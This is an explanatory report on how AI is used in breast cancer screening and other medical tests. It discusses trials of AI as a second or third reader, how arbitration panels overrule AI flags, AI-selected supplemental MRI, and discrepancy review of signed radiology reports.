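Adding a more sensitive reader raises the first factor, but this does little good if arbitrators dismiss most of the extra flags.

AI can take three roles in this process. It can replace the second reader, which cuts the number of readings by nearly half but loses whatever that person would have caught. It can act as a third reader, whose flags go to arbitration along with everyone else's. Or it can serve as a safety net, where two people read without it and senior staff then review the case of any woman the readers cleared but the AI flagged.

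### ScreenTrustCAD

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, an early prospective study of AI as an independent reader, which took place at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI product read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's opinions. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case with the AI's score and marks in front of them. Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could work out what would have happened with other combinations of readers.

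| Initial readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI produced 21 percent more flags but 4 percent fewer recalls, because the discussions removed so many false alarms. It also increased the number of cancers found by 4 percent (confidence interval 0 to 9 percent).

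With AI as the only initial reader (last row), the programme would have found almost as many cancers as with two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers but also led to 695 more recalls, or about 46 for each extra cancer. The "AI alone" result still relied heavily on people, because two radiologists discussed every case the AI flagged.

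The study included only cancers diagnosed within three months of screening, so it can't show how many cancers all three readers missed. It also can't compare interval cancers between the strategies, because every woman had all three readings. Lunit, which makes the AI product, paid some of the hospital's costs.

### Correct warnings that arbitrators dismissed

Researchers need to follow the women for years to find out what arbitration discards. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, most from 2016, and analysed 45,602 after exclusions. They knew whether each woman had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. That period includes the next screening round, which in the UK comes after three years.

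The study's human arm used the opinions of the two original NHS readers. Its AI arm kept the first reader's opinion but replaced the second reader's with the output of Google's mammography AI. Whenever a centre's rules required arbitration, a pair of present-day readers examined the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Twenty-two readers made 8,732 of these decisions. In the AI arm, they saw boxes around the areas the AI had marked as suspicious, but no scores.

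| | Two human readers, before arbitration | Two human readers, after | One human reader and AI, before | One human reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
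| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the "before" columns, a woman counts as flagged if either reader flagged her. The overall sensitivities look low because the study included cancers that appeared up to three years later, many of which were not visible on the first mammogram. They aren't comparable with the 80.5 percent sensitivity in MASAI, which left out cancers found at the next screening.

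After arbitration, the AI arm was about as accurate as the human arm. Its sensitivity was 1.2 points higher (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2) and its specificity 0.3 points higher. The study's goal was to show that AI was no more than 5 points worse on either measure, and the results were well within that margin. A 5-point margin is very generous for specificity, since it would allow about 50 more false alarms per 1,000 women, but the result would also have met a narrower one.

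Arbitration removed most of the AI's potential gain in earlier detection. Going by the percentages, the AI arm flagged 473 of the 723 cancers before arbitration and the human arm 403, a lead of 17 percent. After arbitration, the counts were 356 and 347, a lead of less than 3 percent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested the same AI at five services, simulated a gain in detection of 17.7 to 20.2 percent but did not include arbitration. Planners relying on such a simulation would expect far more extra cancers than are likely to remain after arbitration.

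Arbitrators also dismissed many correct warnings from people. They upheld the warnings for 21 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers flagged in the human arm (41 percent), compared with 31 of 124 in the AI arm (25 percent). A Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, similarly found that radiologists had noticed and discussed something at the previous screening in 26.1 percent of women who later had an interval cancer, compared with about 10 percent of all women screened. Roughly half of the women discussed had further tests, which found no cancer. Recalling a woman whose warning was dismissed therefore might not always have led to a diagnosis.

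Arbitration is also somewhat inconsistent. By definition, the original NHS process had recalled every woman whose cancer it found at screening, but the study's arbitrators, working from the same two opinions, dismissed 26 of those 352 women in the human arm. The study's decisions did not affect patients' care, and for 954 women the paperwork did not show where the original reader had seen the problem. Still, a different pair of arbitrators might well have decided some of these cases differently.

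### Where the AI had put its marks

In 93 cases, the AI correctly flagged a woman with cancer but the arbitrators overruled it. The original readers had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. Warren and colleagues then checked whether the AI had marked the right place in the 84 women for whom experts had recorded where the cancer was or later appeared.

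| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one wrong place | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only wrong places | 36 |

In 36 of the 84 cases, the AI correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong spot. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue there and cleared her was judging the mark correctly. Further tests might have found the cancer by luck, but these flags were not usable detections, so the fall from 32.4 to 8.8 percent overstates what was lost in arbitration.

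AI often seems to mark the wrong place when it flags early cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI model marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. Studies that count any flag on a woman who later has cancer as a success will overstate how well the AI detects cancer.

The other 48 women's cases are harder to explain. Extra marks may have distracted the arbitrators, since the 93 overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Earlier mammograms probably mattered too, as they were available for 75 percent of the overruled cancers but only about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI doesn't use earlier images, so a reader who sees that a spot hasn't changed in three years has a good reason to overrule the AI, although a slow-growing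 cancer can also look stable. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 considered it unreliable when earlier images existed.

The arbitrators had a difficult job because about 93 percent of the cases they saw were women without cancer. They overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, but also on 93 women with cancer, so they dismissed about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. Recalling all of these women to catch the 93 cancers would have caused too many false recalls by the programme's own standards, since it made about four for each cancer after arbitration.

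### How much work a second AI reader saves

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations at centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations at centre 2 (every flag) | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

The AI could not read 8.7 percent of the original 50,000 cases, for example because the woman had implants or did not have exactly four images. Two people would still have to read those, which reduces the saving in readings to 46 percent.

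Arbitration increased by different amounts at the two centres mainly because their readers flagged women at different rates. Readers at centre 2 knew that a panel would check every flag, and they flagged many more women. The AI flagged about as many women at both centres, so it added much more to the arbitration load at centre 1. A hospital therefore can't predict its arbitration workload from the AI's accuracy alone.

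Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time would fall by 36 percent at centre 1 and 44 percent at centre 2 if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Their own counts don't seem to support these figures. On the same assumption, the counts give savings of about 33 and 34 percent, or 31 percent overall once two people read the mammograms the AI can't. The companion study's estimate for five services is 32 percent. Reading time would still fall unless an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading.

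Replacing the second reader with AI could free radiographers' time but give consultants more work, because some NHS services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, and the NHS guidance requires anyone who arbitrates alone to be at consultant level. In Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving the screen reading would have only a low to moderate effect on breast radiologists' total workload, because each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and they spend much of their day on other tasks.

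A badly set threshold could also give arbitrators too many cases to handle. In the silent NHS run that led to new thresholds for Google's AI, the AI initially flagged 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women at the two services, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. In a live service, nearly all of those extra flags would have gone to arbitration until someone raised the threshold.

No large UK trial has yet tested replacing one of the two readers with AI when women's care depends on the result. EDITH, which began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026, is meant to do so. It will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). It will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists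 welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### GEMINI: a safety net after two human readers

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, in which AI could add to the cases people found but not remove any. Women screened in the Grampian region of Scotland between February and October 2023 had their usual double reading, with a third reader settling disagreements. A commercial AI product called Mia also read the mammograms, but nobody saw its results until the human decision was final. If the human readers had cleared a woman but Mia had flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammograms again with the AI's marks.

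Among 10,889 women, routine reading found 106 cancers. Senior readers then did 1,345 extra reviews prompted by the AI, recalled 55 more women and found 11 more cancers. This was an increase of 10.4 percent, or one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Of the extra recalls, 20 percent led to a cancer diagnosis, similar to the 21.9 percent for the centre's routine recalls.

Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. Of the four in situ cancers, three were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive. Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, where a third reader cleared them after one of the two original readers had flagged them. The AI prompted another review of those four cases.

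The senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 flags, for these reasons:

| Reason for dismissing the flag | Share |
|---|---|
| No notable change since an earlier mammogram | 53.6% |
| The marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
| Nothing visible in the marked area | 2.4% |
| Earlier tests of the same area had found no cancer | 1.6% |

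More than half of the dismissals relied on information the AI didn't have. An AI that could compare a mammogram with earlier ones might prevent many of these reviews, and Warren and colleagues also suggest this.

Sixty-three percent of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. These led to only seven recalls, although three of the seven women had cancer. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI critically and override it easily, but it might equally mean that the readers had got used to dismissing it. Counting how many of the 1,290 women later had a cancer in the marked place would show which is right, but the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not yet available. Until it is, we know that the safety net caught 11 cancers but not how many were missed despite it.

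A higher threshold would have cut the reviews from 1,345 to 896 and the recalls from 55 to 45, but one of the 11 cancers would have been missed. Some programmes would gladly do 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls to find one more cancer, while others wouldn't have the staff.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated ways to recover the time. In their main scenario, the AI replaces the second reader whenever it and the first reader both judge a mammogram normal, and the safety net stays in place. All the extra cancers are still detected, recalls hardly change, and human readings fall by 31 percent if one person does each extra review or 19 percent if three do. But the first readers in the study knew that a colleague would also read every mammogram. They might read differently if they knew that only software would check their normal results, and a simulation can't capture that.

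### When the AI never sees the mammogram

In GEMINI, the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of those eligible, never reached the AI because an old coding error ended a session whenever the software had been idle for 30 minutes. Another 1,260 examinations reached the AI, but the product could not read them.

The fault doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since human readers detected cancer and recalled women at nearly the same rates in the affected and unaffected groups. But it meant that the affected women didn't get the extra check. At the rate seen in the rest of the study, the AI would have helped find four or five more cancers among them.

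These women still had two human readers, so they were no worse off than before the study. If AI had replaced the second reader, the same fault would have left them with one reader unless the system detected the missing reading and assigned another person. A service that uses AI as one of its two readers needs a way to confirm that each mammogram has had both readings.

### AI as a third reader in Germany

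In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added AI to double reading at six sites run by one German screening unit. Two radiologists and Transpara, the product used in MASAI, separately read the mammograms of 15,356 women. Any flagged case went to a consensus meeting of the two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's results.

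The programme found 115 cancers, including ten that only the AI had flagged. This was 9.5 percent more than double reading found. Cases sent to the consensus meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838.

It is uncertain how much those ten women benefited. One had an in situ cancer, and the other nine had invasive cancers of a type that tends to grow slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cancers may never have caused harm. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, which are an aggressive type. The average radiologist missed about two of those 12, but the numbers are too small to show that AI is worse at finding dangerous cancers. The researchers estimate that if AI had replaced one of the radiologists, the programme would still have found the ten cancers that only the AI detected, but would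 have missed four or five others.

### How panels treat a flag that only the AI raised

Subtracting the results for two human readers from those for two readers plus AI shows what happened to the flags that AI alone contributed.

| | Extra cases flagged by AI | Women recalled | Share recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues (Sweden) | 1,898 | 87 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% |
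| de Vries and colleagues (Scotland) | 1,345 | 55 | 4.1% | 11 | 20% |
| Lehnen and colleagues (Germany) | 861 | 149 | 17.3% | 10 | 7% |

In Sweden, the radiologists recalled 40 percent of the women whom at least one colleague had flagged, and 15 percent of those recalled had cancer. They recalled fewer than 5 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and 22 percent of those recalled had cancer. This pattern is consistent with the radiologists demanding stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made the radiologists more likely to clear the woman.

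That may be reasonable, because two negative opinions are real evidence and most flags raised only by AI were false. But it could be excessive, because when both colleagues miss a cancer, the panel counts their opinions against the AI, which may have seen it. The German panel recalled patients much more readily, with about 15 recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with about five in the other two studies. Without long-term follow-up, nobody can tell whether the Swedish and Scottish readers recalled too few patients or the German readers recalled too many.

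### Does it matter who gave the first opinion?

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how a second reader responds to a first opinion from AI. Four radiologists in Strasbourg each served as second reader for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader's marks on each case came from either another radiologist or a commercial AI product, chosen at random. A separate random choice determined whether the second reader was told which it was. The second reader's decision was final, with no arbitration.

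The final decision was right for 80.8 percent of breasts when AI read first and 85.0 percent when a radiologist did. The AI was the weaker first reader because, at the threshold the researchers chose, it raised many more false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but caught only 20 of 52 misses, which were again harder to catch because no mark pointed to them.

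When first opinions were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first opinion came from AI. Sossavi and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists examined AI opinions more critically. An equally plausible reason is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Many were false marks on harmless calcifications, and the second readers corrected 63 percent of the AI's false marks on large calcifications but only 21 percent of those on benign masses.

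Knowing who had read first seemed to help second readers, who corrected an error in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew and 13.6 percent when they didn't. But this comparison combines AI and human first readers, so it doesn't show that the label "AI" in particular made second readers more careful.

The second readers dismissed 13 correct cancer flags, all from the AI. In six of these cases, the radiologist didn't know the marks came from AI, so something about the marks themselves, rather than bias against AI, must explain at least some of the dismissals. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and some of the images also had false marks, as in the London study.

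The proportions would be different in real screening, because the second readers had no earlier mammograms to compare and cancer was far more common than in a normal population. How common cancer is changes how people read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 59 percent of a set of examinations when half of them showed cancer, compared with 34 percent of the same examinations in ordinary screening.

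### After a panel overrules the AI

To help arbitrators keep more of the correct flags, Warren and colleagues propose showing how confident the AI is in each mark, stating what kind of abnormality it has found, reducing false marks, and telling readers later which flags turned out to be cancer. No trial has yet tested any of these in arbitration. Confidence scores alone may not be enough, since the Swedish radiologists had them and still recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Another proposal is to recall women without arbitration when the AI is very confident, which would keep arbitrators from dismissing those flags but also remove the check on the AI's most confident mistakes.

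A panel could also have options other than immediate recall or a normal result. In the London study, arbitrators overruled the AI on about 2,400 women, of whom 93, or 3.9 percent, had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, compared with 1.6 percent of all women in the study. The overruled group's risk was more than twice the average, even though most of these women were healthy and some of the AI's marks were in the wrong place. Under current practice, they would wait three years for their next mammogram. Warren and colleagues suggest that programmes could instead offer some women an earlier appointment or a different kind of scan, which might reveal a cancer that more readings of the same mammogram would not.

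## Complementary tests

Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so a tumour inside dense tissue can be invisible. Any radiologist, arbitration panel or AI reading that image will then miss it. A complementary test measures something different. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), for example, can show where a tumour takes up an injected contrast agent. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, note that very dense tissue reduces the sensitivity of mammography but not of MRI.

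Hospitals often use a second test to confirm an alarm, such as a biopsy after a flagged mammogram. This catches false alarms but not missed diagnoses, because patients whom the AI cleared never get the second test. A hospital can also give the second test to people with a negative result, to look for disease that the first test missed. Nearly all of these people are healthy, so the hospital needs a good way to choose whom to test.

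### Updating on a second result

A test result changes the probability that a patient has the disease, and the size of the change depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

- after a positive result: new odds = old odds × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- after a negative result: new odds = old odds × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

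Suppose that 6.4 percent of a group of women have cancer despite a clear mammogram, and that they all get a second test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. (The 90 percent figures are assumed.) Out of 10,000 such women:

| Second test | Has cancer | Does not have it | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 576 | 936 | 38% |
| Negative | 64 | 8,424 | 0.75% |

A negative result lowers a woman's risk from 6.4 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the test still misses 64 of the 640 cancers.

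The calculation assumes that the second test works as well in these women as it does in general. Statisticians call this conditional independence. As in the rules for combining two readers, the tests' errors must be independent among women with cancer and among women without it. The tests will still often agree, because both respond to the disease.

A second reading of the same mammogram badly violates this assumption. A radiologist might find 90 percent of cancers overall but only 30 percent of those that other readers have missed. If this radiologist also clears the woman, her risk falls only from 6.4 percent to about 5 percent. A calculation based on the overall figure of 90 percent would wrongly put her risk at 0.75 percent.

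Using a second test based on different physics makes it more plausible that the two tests' errors are independent, but does not guarantee it, since both may miss a very small tumour. Salim and colleagues also point out that MRI is less sensitive to cancer in situ than to invasive cancer. The safest approach is to measure the second test's performance in people who already have the first result, which their trial did in part.

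### MRI after a clear mammogram

The trial, ScreenTrustMRI, took place at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. An AI tool called AISmartDensity scored women's mammograms after radiologists had cleared them. The tool averages the scores of three models: one detects signs of cancer, another estimates the woman's risk of developing cancer within five years, and the third estimates how hard the mammogram is to read. A woman can therefore get a high score even if the AI detects no signs of cancer, because the image could easily hide a tumour. MRI later found cancer in 36 women, and in 16 of them the risk or difficulty score was higher than the score for signs of cancer.

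Of 59,354 women, 4,103 (6.9 percent) had scores high enough to qualify. The hospital invited 3,821 of them, and 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to an MRI scan and 652 to ordinary screening. In the MRI group, 559 women had the scan, and doctors found cancer in 36 of them, or 64 per 1,000 (confidence interval 47 to 88).

| Radiologists' rating of the MRI | Women | Cancers found | Benign biopsies | Not yet resolved |
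|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or benign | 464 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probably benign | 54 | 7 | 24 | 23 |
| Suspicious | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| Highly suggestive of cancer | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The positive predictive value was 37.9 percent for the 95 women flagged on MRI and 50.7 percent for the 71 who had a biopsy. If none of the unresolved findings was cancer, specificity was about 89 percent, close to the value assumed above. Sensitivity is unknown because women with a benign MRI had no further test at that point.

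Salim and colleagues compare their 64 cancers per 1,000 scans with 16.5 in DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. They conclude that selecting women by AI is nearly four times as efficient as selecting them by density. But the trials also differed in other ways. DENSE covered women aged 50 to 75, while Swedish screening starts at 40. The Stockholm radiologists also flagged 17 percent of the scans, compared with about 9.5 percent in DENSE, judging by the Dutch figures, and flagging more scans finds more cancers.

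Flagging more readily can't explain the whole gap, though, because it normally lowers the positive predictive value, and Stockholm's was more than twice the 17.4 percent in DENSE. The women the AI selected probably did have more hidden cancer. It is uncertain how much of that is due to the AI, since only a third of those invited took part and volunteers may have had a higher risk than the rest.

The Stockholm data show that the AI and a density rule select mostly different women. Of the 5,515 women with extremely dense breasts on their mammograms, the AI selected only 682, who made up about a sixth of everyone it selected. Only five of the 36 cancers were in women whose tissue looked extremely dense on MRI. A density rule would have missed most of the others, but it would also have sent to MRI thousands of women the AI did not select, and the trial can't show how many cancers those women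 had.

It is also unclear how many of the 36 cancers needed MRI to be found. Salim and colleagues say that some of the mammograms showed subtle suspicious signs in hindsight. A radiologist who re-read every mammogram with a very high AI score might have caught some of these cancers at a fraction of the cost of MRI, and the researchers planned a study to test this. Finding tumours that left no trace on the mammogram would still require MRI.

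### Late diagnoses after 27 months

Finding more cancers does not by itself show that the women benefit, so the trial's main outcome was "early detection failure", defined as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres or one that has reached the lymph nodes. The Lancet published the result on 30 November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women over 27 months without the extra MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

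In *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, a Swedish report based on the Karolinska Institute's own news release, Gudmundsson (2026) describes the comparison as between women offered MRI and women who continued with ordinary screening. If the analysis kept every woman in her assigned group, the 104 who skipped their scan would have made the benefit of MRI look smaller.

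The effect is large but based on few women. The rates correspond to about 17 failures in one group and three in the other, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just under 2 to almost 20. Some benefit is very likely, but "five times fewer" is only a rough estimate.

Hall reports that interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000, which accounts for most of the total difference of 21.3. Some decrease was inevitable, because a cancer found by MRI can no longer turn up as an interval cancer, whether or not the earlier diagnosis helps the woman.

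The fivefold difference may overstate the benefit, depending on how the trial counted large tumours. About a quarter of the tumours that surgeons removed after the extra MRI measured 17 millimetres or more, and three of the 36 cancers had spread to lymph nodes. If all of these had counted as failures, the MRI group would probably have had more than its three or so failures. The trial may not have counted cancers found by the extra MRI itself. In that case, a 20-millimetre tumour would count as a failure if the next mammogram found it but not if the MRI did.

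As in MASAI, the extra cancers found far outnumbered the late diagnoses avoided, here by 36 to about 14, presumably for the same reasons.

Other trials show why late diagnoses are worth measuring directly. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. The NHS-Galleri trial in England added a blood test for many cancers to ordinary screening. People who had the test had fewer stage 4 cancers, but there was no difference in stages 3 and 4 combined, the trial's main outcome. ScreenTrustMRI did better on its main outcome than either study, although its definition of a late diagnosis includes interval cancers of any size.

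Nobody yet knows whether the extra MRI saves lives. The tool has no approval for clinical use, and Salim and colleagues trained it only on images from one manufacturer's machines. They developed it themselves and applied for a patent. Хусаинов (2026) adds in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* that two of the investigators co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. A trial at other hospitals, run by people with no stake in the tool, would be the obvious next step.

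### A molecular test after an AI-read chest X-ray

Tuberculosis screening uses a second test to confirm alarms. A chest X-ray shows lung damage, which many diseases can cause. A molecular test detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in a sample the patient coughs up. This test is much more specific but costs more, so programmes in poorer countries often can't give it to everyone. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended AI as an alternative to human X-ray readers for deciding which people aged 15 or over should have the molecular test.

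*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin et al., 2021) tested five commercial AI products on the Dhaka X-rays that Dvijotham and colleagues also used for CoDoC. Everyone had both an X-ray and a molecular test. Each of the five products could have halved the number of molecular tests while flagging at least 90 percent of the people who tested positive.

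The best product had a specificity of 74.3 percent at a sensitivity of 90 percent. About 15 percent of the people had a positive molecular test. Out of 1,000 such people, the AI would send about 355 for the molecular test, roughly 137 of them with tuberculosis. The programme would save 645 tests, but it would send home about 15 people with the disease without a molecular test that might have caught it.

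The study could not measure how often both tests missed the same patients, because the molecular test was also the reference standard. If someone had tuberculosis but their sample contained too few bacteria to detect, the study counted them as healthy and scored the AI as correct if it cleared them. People with early disease may well have both faint shadows on the X-ray and few bacteria in the sample, so the two tests probably miss some of the same patients.

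The X-ray and the molecular test can also both raise false alarms in the same patients. Past tuberculosis leaves scars that look suspicious on an X-ray, and Qin and colleagues found that all five products did worse in people who had previously had the disease. A sensitive molecular test can still pick up DNA from dead bacteria after successful treatment. For these patients, two positive results are weaker evidence than the formula implies, and a laboratory culture is a better check because it shows whether the bacteria are alive.

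### Heart ultrasound after an AI-read electrocardiogram

Doctors don't normally use an electrocardiogram to judge how strongly the heart pumps, but AI can find patterns in it associated with weak pumping. A heart ultrasound, or echocardiogram, can then measure the pumping directly.

Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) tested this sequence in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, a randomised trial of 22,641 adults at US primary care clinics. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The AI read electrocardiograms in both groups and flagged about 6 percent of patients, but only one group's clinicians saw its results.

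| | Clinicians did not see the AI result | Clinicians saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who had an ultrasound | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Flagged patients newly diagnosed with weak pumping | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| All patients who had an ultrasound | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| All patients newly diagnosed with weak pumping | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The AI led to about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients with hardly any increase in the total number of ultrasounds. Among flagged patients, every ten additional scans led to roughly four diagnoses.

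Even so, half of the flagged patients whose clinicians saw the warning didn't have an ultrasound. There may have been good reasons for some of these omissions, such as a patient being too ill for the result to matter. But the additional scans still found disease in four cases out of ten, so some of the unscanned patients probably had undiagnosed disease too. Even an excellent complementary test can have little effect if it depends on a busy clinician acting on one more alert.

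Judging by the figures, the AI also missed roughly four in ten of the newly diagnosed patients, whose doctors must have had other reasons to order an ultrasound. This is partly because the researchers had trained the AI to find severe weakness, while the trial also counted milder cases. A clinic that cancelled such ultrasounds whenever the AI result was negative would miss these diagnoses.

### The price of another test

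Extra tests also cause false alarms. In ScreenTrustMRI, 59 of the 559 women scanned (about 106 per 1,000) were flagged but not diagnosed with cancer. That is seven times the false alarm rate in MASAI, though the women in ScreenTrustMRI were at higher risk and 24 of their findings were still unresolved. Thirty-five women had a biopsy that found no cancer.

In the 24 unresolved cases, the two tests disagreed. MRI showed something in each woman that doctors could not then find on ultrasound to take a biopsy. The plan was to scan them again after 6, 12 and 24 months. Some will have waited two years to learn that nothing was wrong, and two decided not to continue.

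Overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused trouble, is harder to count because nobody can identify the women it affects. Five of the 36 cancers were in situ only. Most of the others were invasive, so treatment was more likely to be worthwhile, but 33 of the 36 were hormone-sensitive, a type that often grows slowly. Later screening rounds should help show how many were simply found earlier, as with the extra cancers in MASAI.

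Salim and colleagues estimate that finding a cancer this way costs about as much as finding one by mammography. They assume an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. At 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, each cancer found costs as much as about 155 mammograms. Ordinary Swedish screening finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, or one per 200 mammograms. At the detection rate in DENSE, each cancer found by MRI would cost as much as about 600 mammograms. These figures leave out biopsies and repeat scans, and the rate of 64 per 1,000 would fall in later rounds because the first MRI finds cancers that have built up over years.

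Ultrasound is a cheaper alternative for some women. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that in J-START, a Japanese trial in women aged 40 to 49, adding ultrasound to mammography raised sensitivity from 77 to 91 percent and roughly halved interval cancers. Giving ultrasound to every woman in that group, as J-START did, rather than only to those at high risk leaves no one out but leads to many more visits and false alarms.

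More than half of early detection failures may occur in women the AI does not select for MRI, even though each of them is at low risk. Gudmundsson reports that 4,555 of 59,810 women (7.6 percent) were at high risk, slightly different totals from the 2024 report, and puts the failure rate among low-risk women at just under 3 per 1,000. If that rate applies to all 55,255 remaining women, about 160 of them would have a failure within 27 months, compared with about 120 in the high-risk group without MRI.

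If every high-risk woman were offered MRI and responded as the volunteers did, the programme would avoid about 97 of the 280 failures, or roughly a third. The real figure would be lower because two-thirds of the women invited to the trial didn't take part. Another 282 eligible women weren't invited because the hospital processed their images too late. Offering MRI to everyone else would reach the remaining women, but for each one it would take more than 300 scans and, at the trial's rate, cause over 30 false alarms.

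## Review after the decision

Some patients go home with a disease that every reader and test missed. A hospital can still look for these misses by reviewing finished cases. Finding one within days may still help that patient, while finding one years later mostly helps future patients, because the hospital learns how often its clinicians and its AI are wrong.

### From a disagreement to a phone call

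In a discrepancy review, a hospital compares the AI's output with the report a radiologist has already signed:

1. The AI reads the scan and records whether it shows, say, a blood clot in the lung.
2. A text-reading program turns the signed report into the same kind of yes-or-no answer.
3. If the two answers differ, the software sends the case to a reviewer, who looks at the scan again.
4. If the reviewer confirms a miss, staff correct the report and contact the patient's doctor or the patient.

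GEMINI's safety net worked in much the same way, except that it ran before the women got their results.

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a review that a health system used in daily practice. From March 2020 to September 2022, AI checked 111,674 urgent CT scans for brain bleeds, lung clots and neck fractures. The quality team received an automatic email if the radiologist's report was negative, the AI rated a finding as highly probable, and the radiologist had never opened the AI's output. Only 46 scans met all three conditions, and reviewers confirmed a miss in 26 of them. In 85 percent of these cases, staff corrected the report and passed on the result within 24 hours.

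The last condition keeps the workload tiny, but it excludes every case in which the radiologist saw a correct flag and dismissed it. Arbitrators in the London screening study did this 93 times.

The text-reading program also makes mistakes. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, reviewed 13,049 chest scans and X-rays at an NHS hospital trust and found 330 disagreements. Of these, 109 concerned lung nodules, and 65 of those arose because the program had not recognised the nodule in the report. Such mistakes, which can happen when the radiologist calls the nodule a "lesion", for example, only waste a reviewer's time.

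The opposite mistake hides a missed clot. If the AI flags a clot and the program misreads a negative report as positive, the two results match and nobody looks at the scan again. Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* that one commercial program wrongly classed 3.6 percent of negative reports as positive in an earlier validation. At that rate, a review would overlook about 4 of every 100 misses that the AI had caught.

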